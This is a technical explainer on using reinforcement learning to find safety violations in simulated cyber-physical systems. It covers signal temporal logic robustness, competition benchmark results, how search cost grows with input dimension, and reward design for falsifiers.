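# Finding safety violations in cyber-physical systems with reinforcement learning: search cost, sample efficiency and what a failed search proves

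## What falsification is and how a learning agent does it

A cyber-physical system is a physical process controlled by software, such as a car with an automatic transmission, an aircraft with a collision-avoidance system, or a pacemaker. Engineers usually test such a system in simulation first. Falsification is the search for an input that makes the simulated system violate a stated requirement. Such an input is called a counterexample, and the program that searches for it is called a falsifier. Some falsifiers use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent's actions are the inputs to the system under test, and its reward rises as the system comes closer to violating the requirement.

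Engineers search for failures because they can seldom prove that there are none. Formal verification uses a mathematical model of the system and can, in principle, either find a failure or prove that none exists, but it must account for every possible execution and scales poorly to large systems. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers the alternative, which treats the system as a black box that engineers can run but whose internal workings they can't analyze. The survey separates three tasks. Falsification means finding any failure, most-likely failure analysis means finding the most probable failure, and failure probability estimation means estimating how often the system would fail. The last two require an operating distribution, which gives the probabilities of inputs in real use. Falsification doesn't,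 so it is easier to set up, but a counterexample alone doesn't show how often that failure would occur in operation.

Falsification suits requirements that a single simulation can show to be violated. For example, one run in which the car goes above 120 violates the requirement "the car never exceeds 120". No finite run can refute "the car eventually reaches its goal", because the car might still arrive later. Adding a deadline, such as "within 100 seconds", lets one simulation refute the requirement, so requirements for falsification usually include time bounds.

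### The system as a function

A falsifier treats the system under test as a function that takes an initial state and an input signal and returns an output signal. The input signal assigns one or more values to every moment of the simulation. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a standard benchmark as its running example, a model of a car with an automatic transmission built in the simulation tool Simulink. The inputs are the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325), and the outputs are the car's speed, the engine speed and the selected gear. The car starts at rest and the simulation lasts 50 seconds.

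A search cannot choose a separate value of an input signal for every instant, so falsifiers define the signal by a small number of control points and fill in the rest, either by drawing a curve through the points or by holding each value until the next one. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven evenly spaced control points for the throttle and three for the brake, joined by smooth interpolation. Each test input is a list of ten numbers, so the search has ten dimensions.

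### Signal temporal logic and robustness

The requirement has to be precise enough for a program to check. Most falsifiers use signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on signals over time, introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004). The simplest STL formulas are comparisons on a signal's current value, such as "speed is at most 120". Larger formulas combine these with "not", "and" and "or", and with the operators "always", "eventually" and "until", which apply over a time interval.

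An STL formula is either true or false of a given output signal. If every test satisfies the formula, those results don't distinguish a near miss from a run that was never close to a violation. A search can instead use robustness, a number that measures by how much a behaviour satisfies a requirement (positive) or violates it (negative). *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) develops the rules for calculating robustness in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) is the usual reference for STL itself. The rules calculate a formula's robustness from the robustness of its parts.

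| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| A comparison, such as speed ≤ 120 | The margin: 120 minus the speed |
| not A | The robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two |
| A or B | The larger of the two |
| always A, during an interval | The smallest value A takes in the interval |
| eventually A, during an interval | The largest value A takes in the interval |

Strictly, "always" and "eventually" use the infimum and supremum, which differ from the smallest and largest values only where a signal approaches an extreme without reaching it. "A until B" uses both. Each moment at which B might take over has a score, which is the smaller of B's robustness at that moment and A's lowest robustness up to then. The robustness of "A until B" is the highest of these scores.

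In an example from Corso and colleagues that uses several rules at once, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The aircraft meet this requirement whenever they are far enough apart horizontally or vertically, so the score at each moment is the larger of the two margins. If they are 700 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically, the margins are +200 and −40, and the score is +200. The robustness of the whole flight is the lowest score at any moment.

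Fainekos and Pappas proved that a positive robustness value implies satisfaction and a negative value implies violation. A value of zero is inconclusive because the signal is on the boundary, and its distance is zero whether or not the boundary counts as safe. They also proved that the size of the value is the radius of a tube around the signal within which the result stays the same. For example, if the robustness is +0.4, every output signal that stays within 0.4 of this one at all times also satisfies the requirement. The value can underestimate how far the signal could move safely. In one of their examples, a constant signal could shift by 2 before violating its requirement, but the rules return 1.

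The tube surrounds the output signal, so positive robustness on one input does not by itself show that nearby inputs also meet the requirement. A small change in the throttle may move the speed by more than 0.4. Ruling out violations on nearby inputs also requires a bound on how much the output can change when the input changes slightly, and a black-box simulator does not provide one.

### A near miss and a counterexample

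Under requirement AT1, the car's speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. In STL, the requirement is "always, from 0 to 20 seconds, speed ≤ 120". By the rules above, its robustness is the smallest value of 120 minus the speed over that window, which is 120 minus the peak speed.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show two inputs that fall on either side of the line. Both leave the brake at zero.

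| Throttle at the seven control points | Peak speed in the first 20 seconds | Robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 119.6 | +0.42 | Satisfied |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 120.2 | −0.21 | Counterexample |

The car in the first row goes faster than 120, but only shortly after the 20-second mark, when the requirement no longer applies. The difference between the rows comes mainly from the fourth control point. The seven points are spread over 50 seconds, about 8.3 seconds apart, so the third is at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25. The fourth is outside the 20-second window, but it affects the result because the throttle starts to fall towards it before the window ends. The last two throttle values, at 41.7 and 50 seconds, have no effect on the verdict, but a search with no information about the car still has to choose them.

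Even with the throttle at its limit throughout the run, the speed exceeds the bound by only a fifth of a unit. The violating inputs therefore probably occupy a small corner of the ten-dimensional box. A driver would think of full throttle immediately, but a numerical search that receives only ten numbers and a score has to find it by trial and error.

### Falsification as minimisation

Robustness turns falsification into an optimisation problem, in which the falsifier searches the permitted initial states and input signals for a combination that minimises the robustness of the resulting output. The search ends at the first negative value, even if it is not the minimum, because the initial state and input signal that produced it are a counterexample.

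The function is hard to minimise. Because the rules nest minima inside maxima, it has kinks wherever the worst moment jumps from one time to another, and it is flat in directions that do not affect the worst moment, as with the late throttle values in AT1. It can also have many local minima, low points that are not the lowest. When signals have different scales, a large one can hide changes in a small one. In the aircraft example, the horizontal margin may run to thousands of feet and hide any change in the vertical one. Since the simulator is a black box, the falsifier also has no formula to differentiate.

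For these reasons the classical tools use optimisers that need only the score. Simulated annealing takes random steps and sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local minimum. Evolution strategies keep a population of candidate inputs and generate new ones from the best. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next test. In the standard set-up, all of them choose a whole input signal, run the simulation to the end, get a single score and choose again.

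### The search as a learning problem

Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed when the input is chosen. Their agent chooses it one piece at a time while the simulation runs. They divide the simulated time into equal steps and call one simulation from start to end an episode.

1. The agent receives the current output of the system (for the car: speed, engine speed and gear) and picks the next input value, here a throttle and a brake setting.
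2. The simulator holds that input constant and advances by one step.
3. The algorithm reads the new output and computes a reward, which grows steeply as the robustness at that moment falls.
4. The agent stores the new output and the reward, and updates the rule by which it picks inputs.

When the episode ends, the algorithm checks the complete output signal against the requirement. If the output violates the requirement, the algorithm returns the input signal that the agent produced and stops. Otherwise it discards that signal, resets the simulator and starts the next episode. Only the agent's policy carries over between episodes. The policy is the learned rule that maps an observed output to an input, and Akazaki and colleagues represent it with a neural network. If the search finds no violation, it stops after a fixed number of episodes, called the simulation budget.

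For AT1 with a step of 5 seconds, the agent makes four decisions before the window ends, at 0, 5, 10 and 15 seconds, and chooses two settings each time. If it presses the throttle and the speed rises towards 120, the reward rises too, and the policy becomes more likely to press the throttle in that situation.

Rewarding the agent at every step is difficult when a requirement refers to the future. "After a shift into second gear, the car stays in second for one second" cannot be judged at the moment of the shift. Akazaki and colleagues restrict themselves to requirements of the form "always A", where the truth of A depends on a bounded stretch of time, and they delay judging A until that stretch has passed. Because a simulation is finite, this method is approximate at the start and end of the run. They report no sign that it hurt performance. AT1 fits the form and needs no delay if the episode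 ends at 20 seconds.

They argue that an optimiser which fixes the whole signal in advance needs many simulations because it cannot react to anything that happens during a run. A learning agent does get more data from each simulation. In a 50-second episode with 5-second steps, it collects ten records of observation, action and reward, while the optimiser collects a single score. Corso and colleagues add that the space of complete signals grows exponentially with the length of the simulation, so a policy, which does not have to specify the whole signal, may be easier to optimise on long runs. A policy also copes with randomness in the simulator because it responds to what happens during the run.

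Reinforcement learning improves how the search proceeds but does not extend what it can find, at least for a deterministic model with a fixed starting state, such as the car. Each episode on such a model produces an ordinary input signal, and replaying that signal without the agent reproduces any violation it caused. An optimiser using the same time step could also have proposed the signal. Corso and colleagues list several drawbacks: reinforcement learning may need many samples, its training procedures are complex and sometimes brittle, and it usually requires access to the state of the simulated environment, which some simulators do not expose.

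### The yearly competition

Most comparisons between falsifiers use the benchmarks and rules of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that test or verify systems of this kind. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the current rules for falsification. Each tool attempts each requirement ten times, because most of the algorithms involve chance, and each attempt may use up to 1,500 simulations. The teams run their tools on their own machines and submit the inputs they found. An organiser then checks independently that each input lies in the permitted range and violates the requirement. The report gives the falsification rate, which is the share of the ten attempts that succeeded, and the mean and median number of simulations over the successful attempts only. The baseline is uniform random search, which draws each test input independently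 and evenly from the input space and learns nothing from the results. The requirements come in two formats. In instance 1, the teams choose how to describe the input signal, as long as the choice is reasonable and uses no outside knowledge of the solution. In instance 2, the format is fixed as a piecewise constant signal, which for the car may jump at most once every five seconds. Besides the car, the models include an engine's fuel control, a line of five cars following one another, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance, a steam condenser and a pacemaker.

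Eight tools took part in 2026, and one of them, CRLFal, derives directly from the 2018 formulation. Like that formulation, it builds the input step by step during the simulation. One neural network generates the next input and a second estimates the future reward. The main change is the reward, which measures how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation of the requirement. Its developers entered it only for the fixed format and limited each attempt to 100 simulations, far below the permitted 1,500.

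### What a falsifier could promise

Readers may draw several conclusions from the result of a falsification run, some much stronger than others. The table states each one as it would apply to AT1.

| Promise | Meaning for the speed requirement |
|---|---|
| Reported violations are real | Replaying the reported throttle and brake signals on the model does push the speed above 120 within 20 seconds |
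| The search finds an existing violation eventually (asymptotic completeness) | If the search ran forever, it would hit a violating signal with probability one |
| The search is exhaustive at a stated fineness (resolution completeness) | The search either finds a violation or shows that no violating region wider than, say, five throttle units exists |
| Violations are rarer than some bound | With 95% confidence, fewer than one in a thousand possible inputs break the limit |
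| No violation exists | No permitted throttle and brake signal takes the speed above 120 in time (for AT1, this is false) |

Falsifiers rarely report false violations, because each counterexample is a concrete input that anyone can run to check. However, Khandait and colleagues could not confirm some counterexamples from FalCAuN, a tool that checks the output only at separate moments. In another case, throttle values had to stay below 61.2 degrees, but the export file rounded them up to exactly 61.2 and the validator rejected them. A confirmed violation shows how the model behaves, and whether the physical car behaves the same way depends on how good the model is.

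Asymptotic completeness is a weak guarantee. Uniform random search has it whenever the falsifying volume, the fraction of the input space that violates the requirement, is greater than zero. If that fraction is one in a million, 1,500 random tests have about a 0.15% chance of finding a violation, so the guarantee is of no use to an engineer with a deadline. Resolution completeness would be more useful because a search can achieve it in finite time. Spreading the tests evenly is enough only if the engineer also knows that the robustness cannot fall below zero and recover between two tests.

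A failure can happen often in real use even if only a tiny part of the input space triggers it. Part-X, the only tool to report bounds on rarity in the 2026 competition, bounds the falsifying volume, which measures how much of the input space violates the requirement and counts every input equally. In real use, some inputs are much more likely than others. Ten control points drawn at random almost never amount to full throttle with no brake for 20 seconds, but a driver joining a motorway may do that on purpose.

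Corso and colleagues observe that proving the absence of counterexamples by sampling a black box may take a prohibitively large, possibly infinite, number of tests. Akazaki and colleagues concede that an unsuccessful search does not mean that no counterexample exists, but add that it "suggests the correctness of the CPS model to some extent". They do not quantify this, and their algorithm provides no way to do so.

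Three questions remain open for users of falsifiers built on reinforcement learning. How much more computation does the search need as the input takes more numbers to describe? How many simulations does an agent need before learning saves as many as it uses? Can any falsifier, with or without learning, show that no violation exists?

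## How the cost of search grows with the size of the input space

The number of simulations a search needs depends on whether the goal is to rule out every violation or to find one. Ruling out every violation can take a number of simulations that grows exponentially with the dimension of the input space. The number needed to find one depends on how much of the input space violates the requirement, and some 40-dimensional problems are easier than some 3-dimensional ones. Reinforcement learning can reduce the number of simulations when the agent can use the outputs during a run to measure its progress.

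### Counting dimensions

The dimension of a search is the number of values needed to specify one complete test. In *PART-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) put the initial conditions, the fixed parameters and the description of the input signals into a single list, whose length is the dimension. Each input channel adds one value per control point, each initial condition that the search may vary adds one, and each jump time adds one if the search also chooses when a signal jumps.

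| Model | What the search chooses | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Initial roll, pitch and yaw | 3 |
| Levitating magnet with a neural network controller | 3 values of the reference position | 3 |
| Pacemaker | 5 values of the lower rate limit | 5 |
| Car with automatic transmission (AT1) | 7 throttle values and 3 brake values | 10 |
| Engine fuel control | 10 throttle values and one constant engine speed | 11 |
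| Steam condenser | 20 values of one input | 20 |
| Chasing cars | 20 throttle values and 20 brake values for the first car | 40 |

The car's entry uses the format of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues. The other entries use the fixed format that Khandait and colleagues describe for the 2026 competition.

A complicated system can have a low-dimensional search space. The F-16 model tracks 16 continuous variables, but a test sets only three starting angles, which determine the rest of the simulation. A reinforcement learning agent searches the same number of dimensions as an optimiser, but chooses the values step by step. In the chasing-cars model, it picks two numbers at each of 20 steps, so the search has 40 dimensions. The agent's neural network weights don't count towards the dimension because they are part of the search method, not the test.

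### Ruling out every violation

A passing test rules out violations on nearby inputs only if there is a limit on how quickly robustness can change. To state this limit, we scale each input variable to run from 0 to 1, so that the input space is a d-dimensional unit cube, and measure the distance between two inputs by the largest difference in any one variable. We then assume that robustness changes by at most L, called a Lipschitz constant, per unit of distance. The minimum number of tests follows in four steps.

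1. A test with robustness r rules out violations at every input within a distance of r/L, because robustness cannot fall by more than r over that distance.
2. The inputs within that distance form a small cube whose sides are 2r/L long.
3. If no measured margin exceeds m, each test clears a volume of at most (2m/L)ᵈ.
4. The small cubes have to cover the whole unit cube, which has a volume of 1, so the search needs at least (L/2m)ᵈ simulations.

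For example, if moving an input across its full range can change robustness by up to ten times the largest margin, then L/2m is 5 and the bound grows as follows.

| Dimension | Simulations needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 3 | 125 |
| 10 | 9.8 million |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10¹³ |
| 40 | 9 × 10²⁷ |

At one simulation per second, a single computer would finish the 10-dimensional case in 113 days. A million computers, each running a thousand simulations per second, would need about 290 billion years to finish the 40-dimensional case.

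A cleverer choice of tests cannot beat the bound. If a search stops earlier with every test passed, some input y lies outside all the cleared cubes. Consider a second system whose robustness at any input z is the largest value of rᵢ − L × (distance from z to xᵢ), where xᵢ is the i-th tested input and rᵢ its measured robustness. This is the lowest robustness that the test results and L allow. The second system gives the same result on every test and its robustness never changes faster than L, but its robustness at y is negative. The test results therefore cannot show whether the tested system is safe. Using earlier results to choose each test doesn't help, because both systems return the same results and so lead the search to the same tests. Computer scientists call this an adversary argument, because it is as if an opponent decided where to put the violation after seeing all the tests.

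The bound counts calls to the simulator, so faster computers and better optimisers do not lower it, but more information about the system can. For example, if an engineer knew that increasing the throttle or easing the brake never reduces the car's speed, one simulation with full throttle and no brake would show whether AT1 holds for every possible signal.

The bound is also weak when some inputs leave a large margin. A car that stays at rest satisfies AT1 by 120, so m is large and the formula may give a small number. The bound matters most for systems that always operate close to a limit. The steam condenser must keep its pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of the run, so its margin cannot exceed 0.25. If L were 2.5, ruling out violations over its 20 inputs would take 9.5 × 10¹³ simulations.

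Many cyber-physical systems have no finite L because their software switches between modes. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022) discusses a requirement that forbids a particular sequence of gears. A gear either matches or it doesn't, so the robustness is a positive constant when the car meets the requirement and a negative constant when it doesn't. A tiny change in the throttle can make the gearbox shift earlier and switch the robustness from one constant to the other. A positive value therefore shows only that the tested input meets the requirement, and no finite number of tests can rule out a violation elsewhere. Pedrielli and colleagues accept that robustness can jump and assume only that it is locally continuous. Their algorithm, Part-X, divides the input space into regions and fits a separate statistical model to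 each. It produces probability estimates and does not rule out every violation.

### Finding one violation

Uniform random search finds its first violation after 1/p simulations on average, where p is the falsifying volume. Its chance of finding one within N simulations is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Neither formula contains the dimension. Adding an input that has no effect on the requirement raises the dimension by one and leaves p unchanged. In the covering bound, the same input multiplies the number of simulations by L/2m, because a search without information about which inputs matter has to cover that input's range too.

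Dimension does matter if a violation requires many inputs to be right at once. In the competition's fixed format, four throttle values and four brake values act during AT1's 20-second window. Suppose a violation requires each throttle value to be in the top tenth of its range and each brake value in the bottom tenth. Then the probability p that a random input causes a violation is 10⁻⁸, and random search needs 100 million simulations on average. The real figures for AT1 are unknown, but random search failed in all ten attempts in 2026, a total of 15,000 simulations.

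In the competition's results for random search, the number of simulations needed to find a violation is only loosely related to the dimension of the input space. The published averages leave out failed attempts, so they understate how many simulations hard requirements need. On the pacemaker, for example, six attempts succeeded after 576 simulations on average and four failed after 1,500 each. That makes about 9,455 simulations for six violations, or one violation per 1,576 simulations. The last column below applies this calculation to every row and assumes that each failed attempt used its whole budget.

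| Requirement (fixed input format) | Dimension | Successful attempts out of 10 | Simulations per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, standard tolerance (NN) | 3 | 10 | 277 |
| Magnet, wider tolerance (NN, β = 0.04) | 3 | 4 | 2,608 |
| Pacemaker | 5 | 6 | 1,576 |
| Steam condenser | 20 | 0 | None in 15,000 |
| Chasing cars, CC2 | 40 | 10 | 12 |
| Chasing cars, CC1 | 40 | 10 | 16 |
| Chasing cars, CC3 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
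| Chasing cars, CC5 | 40 | 10 | 37 |
| Chasing cars, CCx | 40 | 6 | 1,397 |
| Chasing cars, CC4 | 40 | 0 | None in 15,000 |

Random search needed over twenty times as many simulations for the standard magnet requirement, which has 3 input dimensions, as for CC2, which has 40. The six chasing-cars rows are a better comparison because they share the same model and dimension, and the number of simulations still ranges from 12 to more than 15,000. CC4 can be violated, since the reinforcement learning tool CRLFal found a violation in eight of its ten attempts.

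The wording of the two requirements helps explain the difference. CC2 is violated when the gap between the last two cars stays below 15 for 30 seconds. About one random input in twelve causes this, so no particular throttle or brake value can matter much. CC4 requires every 30-second window to contain the start of a five-second period in which the gap is at least 8. To violate CC4, an input must prevent any such period from starting for a whole window, so the cars must stay much closer together.

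The 1/p figure applies to a search that starts with no information about the system. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a large language model the requirement and the names of the inputs and outputs. On six requirements, including AT1, the first input the model proposed violated the requirement in every run. A model can use general information about what a throttle does to propose full throttle without trying other values first.

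### What learning step by step can save

An agent that chooses its input during the run has many possible sequences of actions. FalCAuN, the competition tool that learns a finite-state model of the system, is configured to set the car's throttle to 0, 50 or 100 and the brake to 0 or 325, and to choose again every two seconds. That gives six actions per step and ten steps in AT1's 20-second window, so there are 6¹⁰ sequences, or about 60 million.

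Suppose that exactly one of the car's action sequences caused a violation, and that the agent learned only whether each episode had succeeded. With six possible actions at each of ten steps, the agent would have to try sequences one by one, which would take about 30 million episodes on average and 60 million at worst. In general, with A actions and H steps, the search takes on the order of Aᴴ episodes. Reinforcement learning cannot reduce this number, because a failed episode does not show where the agent went wrong.

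Now suppose the lock has a display that shows whether each digit is correct as the agent enters it. The agent can find the first digit within six attempts, keep it, and move on to the second. The agent fails at most five episodes at each position, so it opens the lock within 51 episodes.

The car is like the lock with a display, because its speed after four seconds shows whether the throttle settings so far have helped. A driver who wants to exceed 120 can build on a good start. FalCAuN found a violation of AT1 in all ten attempts, using an average of 448 simulations. It builds a finite-state model from the outputs it observes, then searches that model for a violation. More than one of the 60 million sequences may violate AT1, so comparing 448 with 60 million doesn't measure exactly how many simulations FalCAuN avoided by using the outputs.

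An agent that observes the state, meaning the information that determines how the system will behave from now on, can need far fewer simulations. If two different input sequences bring the car to the same state, whatever the agent learns about the future after one of them also holds after the other. This doesn't contradict the covering bound, which is based only on a limit on how fast robustness changes and doesn't account for such sharing.

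### Lower bounds for reinforcement learning

A deterministic simulator with S states and A actions has S × A state-action pairs, and the only route to a violation may run through the last pair that the agent tries. An episode of H steps tries at most H pairs, so an agent that must be certain of finding the violation needs at least S × A / H episodes in the worst case. About S × A episodes are enough if the agent uses each one to reach a state with an untried action and try that action. The lock with a display has ten positions and six digits, hence 60 pairs, which is consistent with the count of 51 episodes.

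If chance affects what happens in the simulator, the agent has to repeat its actions to learn how often they work. Suppose the simulator has S states and A actions, and the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and 1. A standard result in reinforcement learning theory is that, in the worst case, any agent needs on the order of S × A / ε² episodes to find, with high probability, a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. With 1,000 states, six actions and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 600,000 episodes.

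This result assumes a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and a goal of finding a nearly optimal policy. A falsifier needs only one violation and can stop long before its policy is nearly optimal, so the result isn't a lower bound for falsification in general. It also describes the hardest system of a given size, and a real car may be much easier to search.

Search effort that is polynomial in the number of states can still be enormous, because the number of states can grow exponentially. In the lock without a display, the agent can identify its state only by the full list of digits it has tried in the episode. There are over 12 million such lists, which puts the search effort back in the tens of millions. Physical systems have a similar problem. Dividing each of the F-16's 16 continuous variables into ten bands produces 10¹⁶ states, even though the search has only three dimensions.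 A neural network can apply what it learns to similar states, which helps when similar states lead to similar outcomes, but the bounds for finite systems don't guarantee that they do.

### Choosing the time step

An engineer using a learning agent has to decide how often the agent may change its input. Halving the time step doubles the dimension of the input space and squares the number of possible input sequences. With FalCAuN's six settings, AT1's 20-second window allows 1,296 sequences at a step of five seconds and 3.7 × 10¹⁵ at a step of one second.

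Short steps also make the effects of random exploration less varied. An untrained agent that picks the throttle uniformly at random between 0 and 100 at each step has an average throttle near 50. The standard deviation of that average is about 14 with four steps in the window and 6.5 with 20. The car responds mostly to throttle over several seconds, so rapid random changes cancel out and it rarely goes very fast or very slow. The chance that every throttle value is above 90 falls from one in 10,000 with four steps to one in 10²⁰ with 20.

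Long steps can also exclude the inputs that cause a failure. One of the car's requirements, AT51, is that the car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the 2026 competition, random search found a violation in only one of ten attempts when teams could choose the input format. In the fixed format, where the throttle can jump every five seconds, it found one in all ten attempts, after 20.5 simulations on average. Sudden changes in the throttle probably make the gearbox shift back too soon, and a smoother signal has fewer of them.

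The agent's time step can differ from the interval at which the falsifier checks the outputs. The competition's models use a sample step of 0.01 seconds, although the car's throttle may change only every five seconds. FalCAuN uses one interval for both purposes, and its developers report that it cannot handle requirements with time limits as short as 0.05 seconds. Checking such a requirement this way would take a thousand control points per input in a 50-second run.

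It makes sense to start with the longest step at which the input can still produce the behaviour the requirement is about, then repeat the search with shorter steps. If the new step divides the old one evenly, the agent can still produce every signal it could before. But those signals make up a tiny share of the larger space, so a search with short steps doesn't replace the earlier one.

### Experiments that change the dimension

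Ramezani and colleagues tested several kinds of Bayesian optimisation on the same models with different numbers of inputs. They expected the standard method to perform poorly in high dimensions, and they cite about ten dimensions as the practical limit for one common variant. The method relies on a statistical model that is most uncertain near the edges of the input space, where it has to extrapolate, so in high dimensions the search runs a large share of its tests there. The time needed to fit the statistical model also grows with the cube of the number of tests.

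One earlier remedy was to search a random low-dimensional slice of the input space. Ramezani and colleagues object that the engineer has to guess how many dimensions the slice should have. They add that the method moves any point that falls outside the permitted range to the boundary, so it tests the boundary too often. They chose TuRBO instead, which fits its statistical model only within a box around the best input so far. The box doubles in size after a run of improvements and halves when the search gets stuck. If the box becomes too small, TuRBO starts again with a new one.

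They ran each method 20 times on each requirement, with up to 1,000 simulations per run. The table shows the share of successful runs and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those runs. "Corners and random" is a baseline that alternates between random inputs and corners of the input space, where every input is at its minimum or maximum. The TuRBO column shows the version that did best overall on the hard requirements.

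| Requirement | Dimension | Corners and random | Standard Bayesian optimisation | TuRBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (AT1) | 8 | 100% (5) | 100% (7) | 100% (81) |
| | 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Car stays in fourth gear (AT54) | 8 | 100% (117) | 65% (322) | 100% (84) |
| | 40 | 100% (3) | 100% (1) | 100% (2) |
| Speed limit at low engine speed (AT6b) | 8 | 100% (178) | 95% (143) | 100% (79) |
| | 40 | 0% | 0% | 100% (300) |
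| Chasing cars (CC4) | 8 | 0% | 0% | 80% (348) |
| | 40 | 0% | 0% | 95% (717) |
| Magnet, wider tolerance | 3 | 0% | 35% (230) | 15% (570) |
| | 12 | 100% (83) | 100% (283) | 10% (415) |

When the input space grew from 8 to 40 dimensions, no method could find a violation of AT1 within the budget. A violation requires sustained full throttle, so many more of the 40 input values have to be right at once. AT54 became almost trivial to violate, probably because more frequent jumps in the throttle disturb the gearbox. For AT6b, the outcome depended on the method. Its violations require the engine speed to stay below 3,000, so they lie away from the corners of the input space, where standard Bayesian optimisation concentrates its tests. TuRBO still succeeded in every run, but it needed nearly four times as many tests.

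Contrary to the expected trend, violations in the magnet model were easier to find in a larger input space. The corner-and-random baseline never found one with three values of the reference position, but always did with 12. A wind turbine model with 126 dimensions was easier still, as every method found violations of three of its four requirements within three simulations on average.

For the steam condenser, the form of the input mattered more than the number of values. No method found a violation with inputs of 12 or 20 constant segments. Ramezani and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a violation of the same requirement by feeding the system regular pulses and searching for the right period. Choosing a signal shape that suits the system can therefore help more than improving the optimiser, if the engineer has some idea of which shapes to try.

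Adding other vehicles to a driving scenario also enlarges the search. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) studied a self-driving car that turns left onto a road where other vehicles may speed up, slow down or signal misleadingly. Each vehicle was modeled with 15 possible positions, 15 possible speeds, two possible lanes and a turn signal that was on or off, which gives 900 states. Two vehicles have 810,000 joint states, and five have 5.9 × 10¹⁴.

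One study used dynamic programming to calculate the probability of a collision between two vehicles from every state. The method works backwards from the collisions. A collision has probability 1, a safe ending has probability 0, and every other state gets the average probability of the states that can follow it, weighted by how likely each one is. The amount of computation depends on the number of states, not the number of possible sequences of disturbances. With seven possible disturbances every 0.18 seconds, one other vehicle has 8 × 10¹⁶ possible sequences over 3.6 seconds, but there are only 5.7 million combinations of a state and a disturbance.

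Five vehicles have too many joint states for this calculation, so Corso and colleagues split the scene into four pairs, each made up of the self-driving car and one other vehicle. The four pairs have 3.2 million joint states in total. A neural network then combines the four collision probabilities, weighting each pair according to the current situation. Treating the pairs separately misses collisions that happen only because two other vehicles affect each other. The network therefore includes a fifth estimate, learned from simulations of the whole scene, to account for these collisions.

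The method found more failures than the three sampling baselines in both the two-vehicle and five-vehicle scenarios. Unlike a black-box falsifier, it needs access to the simulator's state and a probability for each disturbance. The experiment covered only two scenario sizes, so it doesn't show how search effort grows with each added vehicle.

None of these experiments varies dimension alone for a falsifier built on reinforcement learning. Ramezani and colleagues tested no learning agents, and when they changed the number of segments, they also changed which signals the search could produce. CRLFal's competition results don't isolate the effect of dimension either, because the fixed format tests each model at only one number of dimensions. A direct test would add input channels that have no effect on the requirement, which keeps the falsifying volume constant, and measure how many more episodes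 the agent needs. Random search would need no more simulations, but an agent would have to learn from its own episodes that the extra inputs don't matter, and how many episodes that would take is unknown.

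## Choosing the reward, the observations and the exploration method

In falsification, the engineer has to design the feedback that the display provided in the previous section's lock example. A reward that rises as the system nears a violation lets the agent recognise a good start, and the observations have to include whatever else it needs to repeat that start. Until the agent has learned something from the reward and observations, the exploration method alone determines which inputs it tries. A design mistake produces no error message. The search runs out of budget without finding a violation, as it would on a system that has none.

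### Turning a minimum into a sum

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards, one for each step. The robustness of "always A" is instead the minimum of A's robustness over time, so a single moment determines it. To account for this difference, Akazaki and colleagues use the reward e^(−ρ) − 1, where ρ is the robustness of A at the current step. The reward is positive when the system violates A, zero on the boundary and close to −1 when the system is far from violating A.

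1. The agent should choose its inputs to make the lowest robustness of A at any time as low as possible.
2. The algorithm looks at A only at the end of each step. Since A depends only on the past, its robustness at step k, written ρₖ, depends only on inputs the agent has already chosen. The target is now the smallest of the ρₖ.
3. A smooth expression replaces the minimum: −log(1 + Σ(e^(−ρₖ) − 1)). The exponential gives the lowest ρₖ the most weight.
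4. This expression falls as the sum inside it rises, so the agent can simply maximise Σ(e^(−ρₖ) − 1). Each term is the reward for one step.

The usual form of the approximation is −log Σe^(−ρₖ), which is below the true minimum by at most log n for an episode of n steps. Subtracting 1 from each term doesn't change the ranking of episodes of equal length. With 20 steps, log n is about 3, so the return may rank two episodes wrongly if their lowest robustness values differ by less than 3.

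The table compares two 20-step episodes. In one, the system stays close to a violation throughout. In the other, it is usually further away, but its safety margin drops below zero once.

| | Steady episode | Dipping episode |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness at each step | 0.1 at all 20 steps | 1.0 at 19 steps, −0.2 at one |
| Violates the requirement | No | Yes |
| Return with the 2018 reward | −1.9 | −11.8 |
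| Return with e^(−20ρ) − 1 | −17.3 | +34.6 |
| Total fall in the lowest robustness so far, from a start at 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The 2018 reward gives the safe episode a much higher return than the one with the violation. The search stops when it finds a violation, so this ranking does its harm before then. If the dip had reached only +0.05, that episode would have come closer to a violation than the steady one, but its return would have been −12.1, so training would have moved the policy away from an input that almost caused a violation.

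Multiplying the robustness by a constant before taking the exponential makes the approximation sharper. In this example, any constant above about 10 ranks the violating episode first. But a larger constant also flattens the reward far from a violation. With a constant of 20, reducing the robustness from 1.0 to 0.9 raises the reward by about 0.00000001, compared with about 0.04 under the original reward.

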